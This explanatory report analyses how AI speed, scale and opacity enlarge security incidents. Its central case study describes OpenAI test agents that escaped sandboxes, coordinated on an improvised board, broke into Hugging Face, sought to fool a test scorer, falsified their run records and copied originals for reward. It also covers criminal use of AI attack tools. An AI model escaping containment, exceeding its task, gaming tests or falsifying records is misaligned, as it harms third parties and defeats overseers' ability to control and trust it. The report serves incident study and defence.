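# How the Speed, Scale and Opacity of AI Systems Can Turn Security Incidents into Large Harms

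## What is an AI security incident, and what decides how much harm it does?

A security incident is an event that breaks the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. For most of the history of computing, a person either typed the commands behind each incident or wrote the program that ran them. AI systems now take part too, sometimes because a criminal is using one and sometimes because one has acted outside the limits of a test. They can act faster than people, run as many copies at once, and leave even their operators unsure what they did. A break-in that involves AI may therefore spread further before anyone stops it.

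Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, and a clinic breaks it by emailing one patient's test results to another. Integrity means that information stays correct and that only authorised people change it. A fraudster who alters the account number on an invoice breaks integrity even if no secret leaks. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and a railway loses it when its ticket site is down all day.

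The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security incident* more broadly. Its glossary entry, which gathers wordings from several federal standards, includes any event that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" one of the three properties, as well as any violation of an organisation's own security policy. The wording that comes from federal statute requires imminent danger instead of potential danger. If potential harm is enough, a stolen password that nobody has used is already an incident, whereas it is a near miss under the narrower definition, which requires that something has actually broken.

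### Models, agents and instances

A chatbot uses a model, which is a very large set of numbers produced by training on enormous amounts of text. When someone types a question, a computer uses those numbers to work out a reply. The reply is only text, so if it contains a bad command, nothing happens until a person runs it.

An agent works without that pause. Developers make an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for controlling a computer), and letting it run in a loop. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. One request, such as finding out why a website is slow and fixing it, can set off hundreds of steps with nobody watching each one. Six cyber agencies from five countries add in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that some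 agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. More agents may then be at work than a person started.

An instance is one running copy of a model or agent. Two people who use the same chatbot at the same moment are talking to two instances of one model. Starting another takes computer time but no new training, so thousands can run together. In July 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board and 700 that went on to join the attack. Instances of one model share its weaknesses, but the six agencies point out that they can act differently even when given identical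 prompts, partly by chance.

### Tool, intruder, target

In an AI security incident, an AI system is the attacker's tool, an intruder that nobody meant to send, or the target.

The best-documented early case of attackers using AI as a tool dates from September 2025, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, noticed a group using its Claude Code agent against roughly thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the group was working for the Chinese state. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got into a small number of the targets.

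The Hugging Face break-in is the standard example of an unintended intruder. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had escaped the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and compromised Hugging Face's servers. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in three incidents.

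In some incidents, the AI system is the target. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites a case in which investigators got ChatGPT to reveal phone numbers and home addresses from its training data, a loss of confidentiality. Hoffmann found that most of the attacks on AI systems recorded in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 cases, were experiments that hurt nobody.

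In *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose one class for attacks on AI and another for misuse or malfunction of AI. This puts the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in in the same class. Hoffmann separates misuse from failure because the remedy depends on who meant to do harm, and this separation seems better for security incidents. A company can ban a human attacker's accounts, as Anthropic did, and the police can look for a culprit. When the intruder is a developer's own test model, the developer can shut it down but may not know that it needs to.

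An AI system can also be both the target and the tool in a single incident. The hackers of 2025 had to defeat Claude's safeguards before they could use it.

### How long an incident lasts

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until someone responsible notices it. Containment time runs from the same action until the activity stops, so it includes detection time. Notification time runs from detection until the affected party hears about it. Suppose a burglar enters a shop at midnight, a guard notices at two and gets the burglar out at three, and the guard's firm phones the shopkeeper at eight. Detection time is two hours, containment time is three and notification time is six.

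In real cases, containment can come piece by piece. After noticing the espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it identified them. The public learned of the campaign about two months after that. It can also be unclear whose detection counts. Hugging Face spotted the July intruder itself, but Forlini writes that OpenAI did not know for about a week that the intruder was its own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsolved questions, which are when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether harm spread over many deployments of one model is one incident or many. The paper also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents, so automated monitoring evidently misses a good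 deal.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might find a working password, but a routine restart ends its run before it logs in. People have little reason to record such an event because nobody has lost anything. But its causes are the same as if the agent had logged in, so a company that records near misses can learn from them without first suffering a disaster. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries track near misses as a formal part of detecting trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Organisations that record AI incidents also disagree on whether to count near misses. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) counts only those that led to harm, and the laws that require companies to report incidents set other thresholds.

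### A simple account of harm

Much of what makes one incident worse than another fits into a single multiplication:

harm = actions per hour per instance × number of instances × hours until containment × average harm per action

An action is a step an agent takes against a system, such as trying a password or opening a file. Speed raises the number of actions per hour, and scale raises the number of instances. Opacity means that secrecy, complexity or lack of expertise makes it hard to know what a system did and why. It increases the hours until containment, because people cannot stop an incident until they notice it, and they hesitate when they do not understand it.

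Suppose an attack uses 100 AI instances that each take 20 actions an hour, or one every three minutes, a pace that a person at a keyboard could match. In 24 hours they take 100 × 20 × 24 = 48,000 actions, and if one action in 1,000 succeeds, the attack has 48 successes. If someone stops the attack after an hour, the instances have taken 2,000 actions and had about two successes.

| Containment time | Actions | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
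|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 100 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 2 | about 86% |
| 24 hours | 48,000 | 48 | almost 100% |

The last column also assumes that each action succeeds or fails independently of the others, so the chance that all *N* actions fail is 0.999 to the power *N*. Stopping the attack after an hour instead of a day prevents 96 per cent of the successes, but in about six cases out of seven at least one action has already succeeded by then. Whether an hour is quick enough therefore depends on the kind of harm. It is a great improvement when each success adds to the loss, as when customer records are copied one account at a time, but it may not help at all if the first success gives away the master password.

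A decrease in one term can also offset an increase in another. A company that goes from 100 agents to 1,000 has to cut its containment time from 24 hours to 2.4 hours to keep the harm at the same level. Failed attempts outnumber successes by 999 to one, and each is a potential warning. An operator who responded to the failures in the first ten minutes would, more often than not, stop the incident before any attempt succeeded.

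Actual incidents suggest realistic values. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early morning of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or some 163 an hour over just under 108 hours. This rate is far below the 2,000 an hour in the example, but the activity lasted four and a half times as long, so the total was more than a third of the example's 48,000. The true rate was probably higher, since investigators could count only the actions they recovered. For the espionage campaign, Anthropic reports thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Two per second would be 7,200 an hour, although a request and an action are not quite the same unit. Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day, so dramatic rates should be treated with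 some caution.

Harm per action deserves as much attention as the counts, and it is the hardest of the four to estimate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the last recovered action, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers to the public. Spread over 17,600 actions, that is very little harm per action. Harm per action depends a lot on what an agent can reach. An agent that can only read a calendar cannot empty a bank account, however fast it acts. The agencies behind the Australian guidance write that the privileges an organisation gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce", and they advise against ever granting broad access.

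An average also hides how much incidents differ in severity. In the year to August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, with or without AI, and rated 80 of them (a little over 4 per cent) nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

The four quantities are also not independent. The six agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring and that their long, repetitive logs make it hard to pick out what matters. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, also questions whether the usual means of monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. If they don't, speed increases both the number of actions per hour and the number of hours until containment. Large numbers of agents could shorten that time, because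 a thousand agents leave more traces than one. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

The formula treats the number of instances as fixed, but Forlini reports that the 700 agents in the July attack joined gradually, hundreds of them within hours of one agent finding a way in. An attack that doubles at regular intervals soon exceeds any estimate made in its first hour. The harms from each success may also not be separate, because when many organisations depend on one supplier, a single success against that supplier can harm all of them at once.

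Public reaction is missing too. After the July break-in, Hugging Face began replacing its own passwords and keys more widely as a precaution. It also recommended that users replace their access tokens (the codes that let their programs log in) and check their accounts for recent activity. Much of that work fell to people whose accounts the intruder may never have touched, and the total effort depends on how many of them saw the notice and how worried it made them.

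## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

There are three detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, each by people who had direct evidence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is based mainly on logs the agents left behind. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, uses its internal records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which the three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, studied during six days at OpenAI. The accounts give the same order of events but differ on a few times of day and on what the agents were after.

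### The warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In a typical task, an agent gets some software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to fetch a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that the break-in worked. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products so that the test would measure what the agents could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them away from the internet and from one another. They got the ordinary software packages they needed through a shared internal service.

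Agents had been misusing that service since the spring. On 8 May, in a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent looked for a way to reach the internet through the package service but did not find one. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking others to upload a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that no person had planned. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed one of them using the board.

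Some of this early activity involved Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, one agent used a Hugging Face user's access token on 13 May to look for a missing file, and other agents used six users' tokens on 26 May. The researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found signs of broader activity, in which agents had compromised two user accounts and mapped part of the platform's network, according to *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026). Cross adds that neither OpenAI nor the researchers have direct evidence linking this activity to the July attack.

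On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and the staff on duty traced it to the test and to the message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and it continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the package service late on 4 July and the service failed. OpenAI's responders discovered the administrator-level break-in only after the failure. On 5 and 6 July they revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without its old messages and told the vendor about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

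A decision to stop on 27 June would probably not have been enough on its own to prevent what followed. OpenAI did pause a number of tests after 5 July, with much better evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face still followed within a week. The repair closed the hole that the agents had used, but it did not address the impossible tasks or the fact that the main model had trained during the weeks when the board was open. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the board or what it meant, although the staff on duty had come across it on 27 June. A stop in June would have helped if somebody had used it to investigate why the agents were talking to one another.

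### From 7 to 13 July

The restarted experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are in UTC), and by 00:06 agents had reached the public internet again. Late on 8 July, one agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible, started a new message board to ask for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board.

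On 9 July, agents took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as their base. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the IT firm noze, reports that agents ran commands there from 04:01, while OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30. By the morning of 10 July, the agents had 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users.

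The break-in began at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. Credentials from that data were on the message board 26 minutes later for any agent to use. An agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later the group had administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent before the first success to above 90 per cent afterwards.

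At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They think some outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. By then, activity had already fallen considerably. noze gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

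| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over the Modal customer's environment |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Agents obtain the 14 user credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers and hundreds more join |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stop, and the rest reach private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download private code, and Hugging Face locks them out |

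### How two companies found one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had reported the attack to the police but did not know whose model had carried it out. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned odd activity in its research systems, with nothing pointing to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's systems and created a new administrator account. Agents running on a different unreleased model also regained administrator access that day, using material the earlier agents had left behind.

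On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to a break-in on its systems, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got in.

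### What the 17,600 actions include

Hugging Face lists 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups, but not all of them were attacks on the company. The first 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before any agent was inside its servers. The other 12,699 are a mixture, because Hugging Face rebuilt the list largely from logs on the Modal customer's environment, which the agents used for many kinds of work. The list also includes answers that agents submitted to OpenAI's test. Most of the actions failed, Hugging Face told Fortune (2026).

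The figure of 17,613 actions overstates the attacks on Hugging Face, but it badly understates the agents' total activity because it comes mostly from one place. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. If they had performed only that many actions between them, each would have averaged about 25 in four and a half days, yet the records of single runs were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

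The message count is better supported. OpenAI gave the outside researchers a copy of the main board, where they identified roughly 63,000 messages, 6,000 files and some material they could not classify, for a total above 70,000. To check their coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the run that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

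### Why the agents did it

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness they name does not permit a break-in. The test's designers did not intend this, and it is often hard to tell in advance which tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The designers estimate that a larger share of the tasks, 30 to 40 per cent, is impossible.

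Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the break-in. But they had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of each run, to check that the agent had earned its flag in the intended way. Hundreds of them therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check instead of submitting the flags they already had. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting those flags would have earned full marks. The agents turned to Hugging Face partly to look for clues on its servers about how the scorer worked.

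Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the clues about the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. They had better evidence on this question because they could read the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. However, they had to leave most of that reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about.

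Agents also acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task. They joined anyway, partly to further the board's shared project and partly out of a general tendency to help other agents. OpenAI traces some of this to training. It had trained the main model to persist for long periods and to work with other agents, and some of its training exercises had rewarded shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later found in its records that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the July incident.

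The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found successful small tests of this in about 7 per cent of the records. In every case they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

### The damage

The break-in did little harm to Hugging Face's customers but more to the company's own systems. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to hold material from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related hacking test. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on the live site and took full control of at least one server. They collected credentials for cloud accounts, the internal network and the staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They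 also edited one private repository, but the edit never reached any released software.

Besides replacing credentials, Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers. Cross says this was about a third of the platform's infrastructure but gives no source. The agents seem to have destroyed nothing. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Each time it sent a cloud service a command that could have deleted or damaged something, it asked only for a simulation.

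The agents also used resources belonging to the Modal customer and to the owner of an account on another online service, though OpenAI found no wider harm to either provider. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside analysis based only on public traces, described previously unknown behaviour, including agents that carried on after a warning from Hugging Face. Researchers may still discover other things the agents did.

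### Speed, scale and time

The number of actions per hour per instance is the hardest factor to estimate. Hugging Face counted actions from one set of records and the outside researchers counted agents from another, so dividing actions by agents gives a rate that means little. Elapsed time is a better guide to speed. The agents went from a first command to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, which is fast, and they did it on a weekend, when fewer people are usually watching. The techniques were familiar. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the operator's speed and autonomy as what was new.

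Scale multiplied the agents' actions and also let them share discoveries and divide up work. One agent's discovery became available to every agent on the board; for example, the first shared credentials appeared 26 minutes after the first leak. One agent with a large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the others information. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran. If they are right, a formula that multiplies by the number of instances underestimates what 700 cooperating agents can do.

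Hugging Face took about 58 hours to contain the attack, measured from the first leak to the last recovered action. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody put them together in time. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Locking the agents out at midnight at the end of 11 July would have prevented 5,022 of the recovered actions, or 29 per cent, and the theft of the four code repositories. It would not have prevented the most serious step, because the agents already had administrator access by then. The company's defences also don't fully explain why the attack ended, since many agents had already stopped for reasons nobody has explained.

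The delay at OpenAI was longer and came after detection. Someone knew about the unusual activity on 27 June, a day after the agents took control of the package service, but the agents kept control until 5 July. OpenAI now says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the June alert also reached the people on duty, and they let the run continue.

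### How far the case generalises

OpenAI ran these agents without the protections it uses for its public products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software around those products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Applied roughly to the July run, a 100-fold reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, and one agent had been enough to find the first way in. The true effect might be larger, because most of the 700 joined only after others had succeeded, and a handful of agents might never have found one another.

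Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do such a thing. It still has some relevance to public products, because the other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though these agents ran with its hacking filters switched off. One of them ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and another read ten protected rows from a private dataset.

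The harm per action was low because the agents, which held stolen credentials and administrator access over a weekend, used them mostly to look for clues about a test. The coordinating agent with the large budget seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it found no link to the test's own servers. A criminal with the same access could have demanded a ransom or planted malicious code in software that other companies download. The July figures therefore give a fair idea of how far and how fast such a group of agents can get, but they are almost no help in estimating the losses from a deliberate attack.

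## How much faster are attacks run by AI, and can defenders keep up?

Most break-ins, like the one at Hugging Face, are a race between an intruder and a defender. The intruder has to get in, gain more powerful access and then take or damage something, while the defender has to notice, investigate, get approval for a response and carry it out. The loss depends on how far the intruder has got by the time the defender finishes.

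### Where the defender's time goes

Suppose a company takes 5 minutes to notice an intruder, 40 minutes to investigate, 60 minutes to get a manager's approval for taking a server offline, and 15 minutes to do it. The response takes two hours. Better software might notice the intruder in half a minute, and AI might cut the investigation to 4 minutes. The response would then take about 80 minutes, and three-quarters of that would be the wait for approval. Further spending on detection could save at most another half a minute.

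The numbers are invented, but an hour for approval is realistic. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". The article also cites a draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, based partly on a private meeting with more than 800 heads of security. Some of them had already suffered AI-run break-ins. The briefing lists approval chains that require a human signature among the hardest gaps to close.

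Faster computers do little for this step. Somebody with enough authority has to be awake, be reachable and understand the alert. That person then weighs a certain loss, such as an afternoon without the company's website, against a suspected break-in that may be a false alarm. The choice is uncomfortable, and waiting for more information usually feels responsible.

### What doubling does

For an attack that proceeds at a steady rate, harm is proportional to the hours until containment, as in the first section's formula, so halving the hours halves the harm. But if each compromised system helps the attacker compromise others, the number of compromised systems after *t* hours is 2 to the power *t*/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time. The table compares a steady attack that takes ten systems an hour with one that starts from a single system and doubles every 3 hours.

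| Response time | Steady attack | Doubling attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60 | 4 |
| 12 hours | 120 | 16 |
| 24 hours | 240 | 256 |
| 48 hours | 480 | 65,536 |

Cutting the response time from 48 hours to 24 halves the damage from the steady attack and divides the damage from the doubling attack by 256. Halving the response time to a doubling attack always reduces the number of compromised systems to its square root. Every three hours of delay doubles that number, whatever the reason for the delay.

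People who approve responses one at a time also can't keep up with this growth. If each decision takes 20 minutes, one manager can approve three an hour. At this doubling time, a dozen compromised systems produce about three new ones an hour, so once there are more than a dozen, the manager falls further and further behind.

The three-hour doubling time is an assumption, and real growth stops when the attacker runs out of targets. If only 2,250 systems are vulnerable, an attack that doubles every 3 hours reaches all of them in about 33 hours. A company that cut its response time from 72 hours to 36 would not save any of them. A defender who starts out slow may therefore have to get much faster before seeing any benefit.

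### Two fast failures without AI

Computer attacks were spreading faster than people could respond long before AI agents existed. The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 was a program that copied itself between servers running Microsoft database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the sixteen doublings that take 48 hours in the example above would take just over two minutes. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic clogged networks badly enough that flights were cancelled and cash machines stopped working.

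No approval process could have dealt with Slammer, since most of the infection was over before a typical on-call engineer could have logged in. But six months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited, and people who had installed the fix did not need to respond quickly.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, suffered a software failure that involved no attacker. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The loss grew steadily rather than doubling, but it was large enough to end Knight's independence.

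Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally did not read them. When the staff did react, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse. A quick response helps only if the people or programs responding have correctly diagnosed the problem.

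### What the warnings of autumn 2026 count

Much of the recent evidence on AI-run attacks concerns Artex, a free penetration-testing tool published in the summer of 2026 by a Chinese security engineer. Penetration testing means attacking one's own network to find its weak points before someone else does. Artex relies on an outside AI model, such as Claude, GPT or China's DeepSeek, and its agents pursue a goal that the user describes in ordinary words. The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation.

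The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes the alert's finding that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* adds that these were the fastest cases, not an average. The figure shows how fast these attacks can be, but not how long a person would have needed against the same targets.

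Skilled people can be quick too. The security company CrowdStrike said in its 2025 threat report that criminal intruders took 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine they controlled to another. The FBI's measure starts earlier in an attack, but a good human team could clearly match its three hours. The change is that less skilled people can now work this fast. The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case, described by a CrowdStrike analyst at a conference, in which an attacker gave an AI model only rudimentary instructions for breaking into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and used a weakness.

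The alert also cites research by Censys, a firm that scans the internet, which found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles open to public view. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and one criminal group may run several. The count also leaves out consoles behind firewalls, so the FBI believes the true total is higher. It shows that the tool had spread widely within a few months, but it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

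Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) relays the FBI's statement that a compromise at ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes the same event as having "enabled access" to them. But according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, or about 7 per cent. The same article reports that a Chinese espionage group used Artex against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Attempts indicate how widely an attacker can reach, while confirmed compromises give a minimum for the damage, because some victims have not noticed yet.

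The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks, followed on 30 November with an alert about Artex and similar programs, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). In it, CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert gives no number, and Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert shows that the problem is real across several levels of government, but it can't be used to measure a trend. CISA's capacity may also affect what it sees. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described the agency in May as having shrinking resources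 and a diminished role.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to AI attack tools in general. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau dated the campaigns to at least October but did not specify which agencies were targeted or who was responsible. The notice lists 102 internet addresses connected with the activity, but they are of limited use as a count of attackers because cloud companies reassign addresses and one attacker can use many. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials suspect hackers linked to China of using Artex against several US government systems, including an unclassified one at the CIA. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the link to China, which denies involvement.

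In a post on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figure. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the centre's annual review, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attackers' use of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These statements can both be true, because attackers can attack more often using flaws that were already known. ITPro reports that 337 of the incidents reported to the NCSC in the year to August needed its support. An equivalent figure for the autumn would let outsiders check the reported rise.

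Japan's breach reports come closest to a count of attacks over time. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rise from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. An increase of nearly eight times is hard to explain by chance, but reports may have risen more than break-ins did. One break-in at a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to report separately, and publicity might have made companies quicker to come forward. Many of the breaches are thought, but not confirmed, to involve AI. AI probably still explains a fair part of the increase, because it came when Artex was spreading and Japanese financial companies were among its known victims.

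### Old weaknesses, tried more often

The NCSC's post is also the best source for the view that the danger is less new than it sounds. The NCSC saw attackers use no novel weaknesses, and it says good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. It also judges that the agents' tools give attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA agrees that the techniques and the targeted flaws are the same as before. The South Korean financial companies that lost the personal data of about 67,000 people to Artex users lacked basic protections, such as a sign-in check beyond the password.

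Anthropic has since observed that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used about as many techniques as groups it rates as medium risk. They stood out because they used an agent to chain the techniques together. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* noted that some researchers questioned how successful and how autonomous the campaign had been. A year after Anthropic's report, several governments have described attacks they handled themselves, so that dispute is mostly of historical interest.

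Organisations have always had old, preventable weaknesses, but many escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Roth argues that AI agents remove this protection, since computing is cheap enough to search through an ordinary company's forgotten websites and outdated programs. The NCSC similarly writes that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". A company with the same defences as last year is therefore less safe than it was, even if attackers have no new techniques.

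Speed can also expose attackers. Current tools set off alarms by making a great many attempts in a short time, and Ireland's cyber agency expects them to blunder into decoy systems. The NCSC warns that this may change if future tools favour stealth. Attackers also still rely on people for slow steps such as negotiating a ransom. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report about a US company that tried to give in to its hackers' demands and was told to wait until they had capacity. This may limit how much money criminals can collect, but it doesn't help a victim whose files stay locked in the meantime.

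### AI on the defending side

Defenders can automate too. Hugging Face first flagged the July break-in with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, then used AI agents to go through the record of the intruder's actions. The company estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days. No human team worked in parallel for comparison, but the estimate is plausible because AI is well suited to reading long, repetitive logs.

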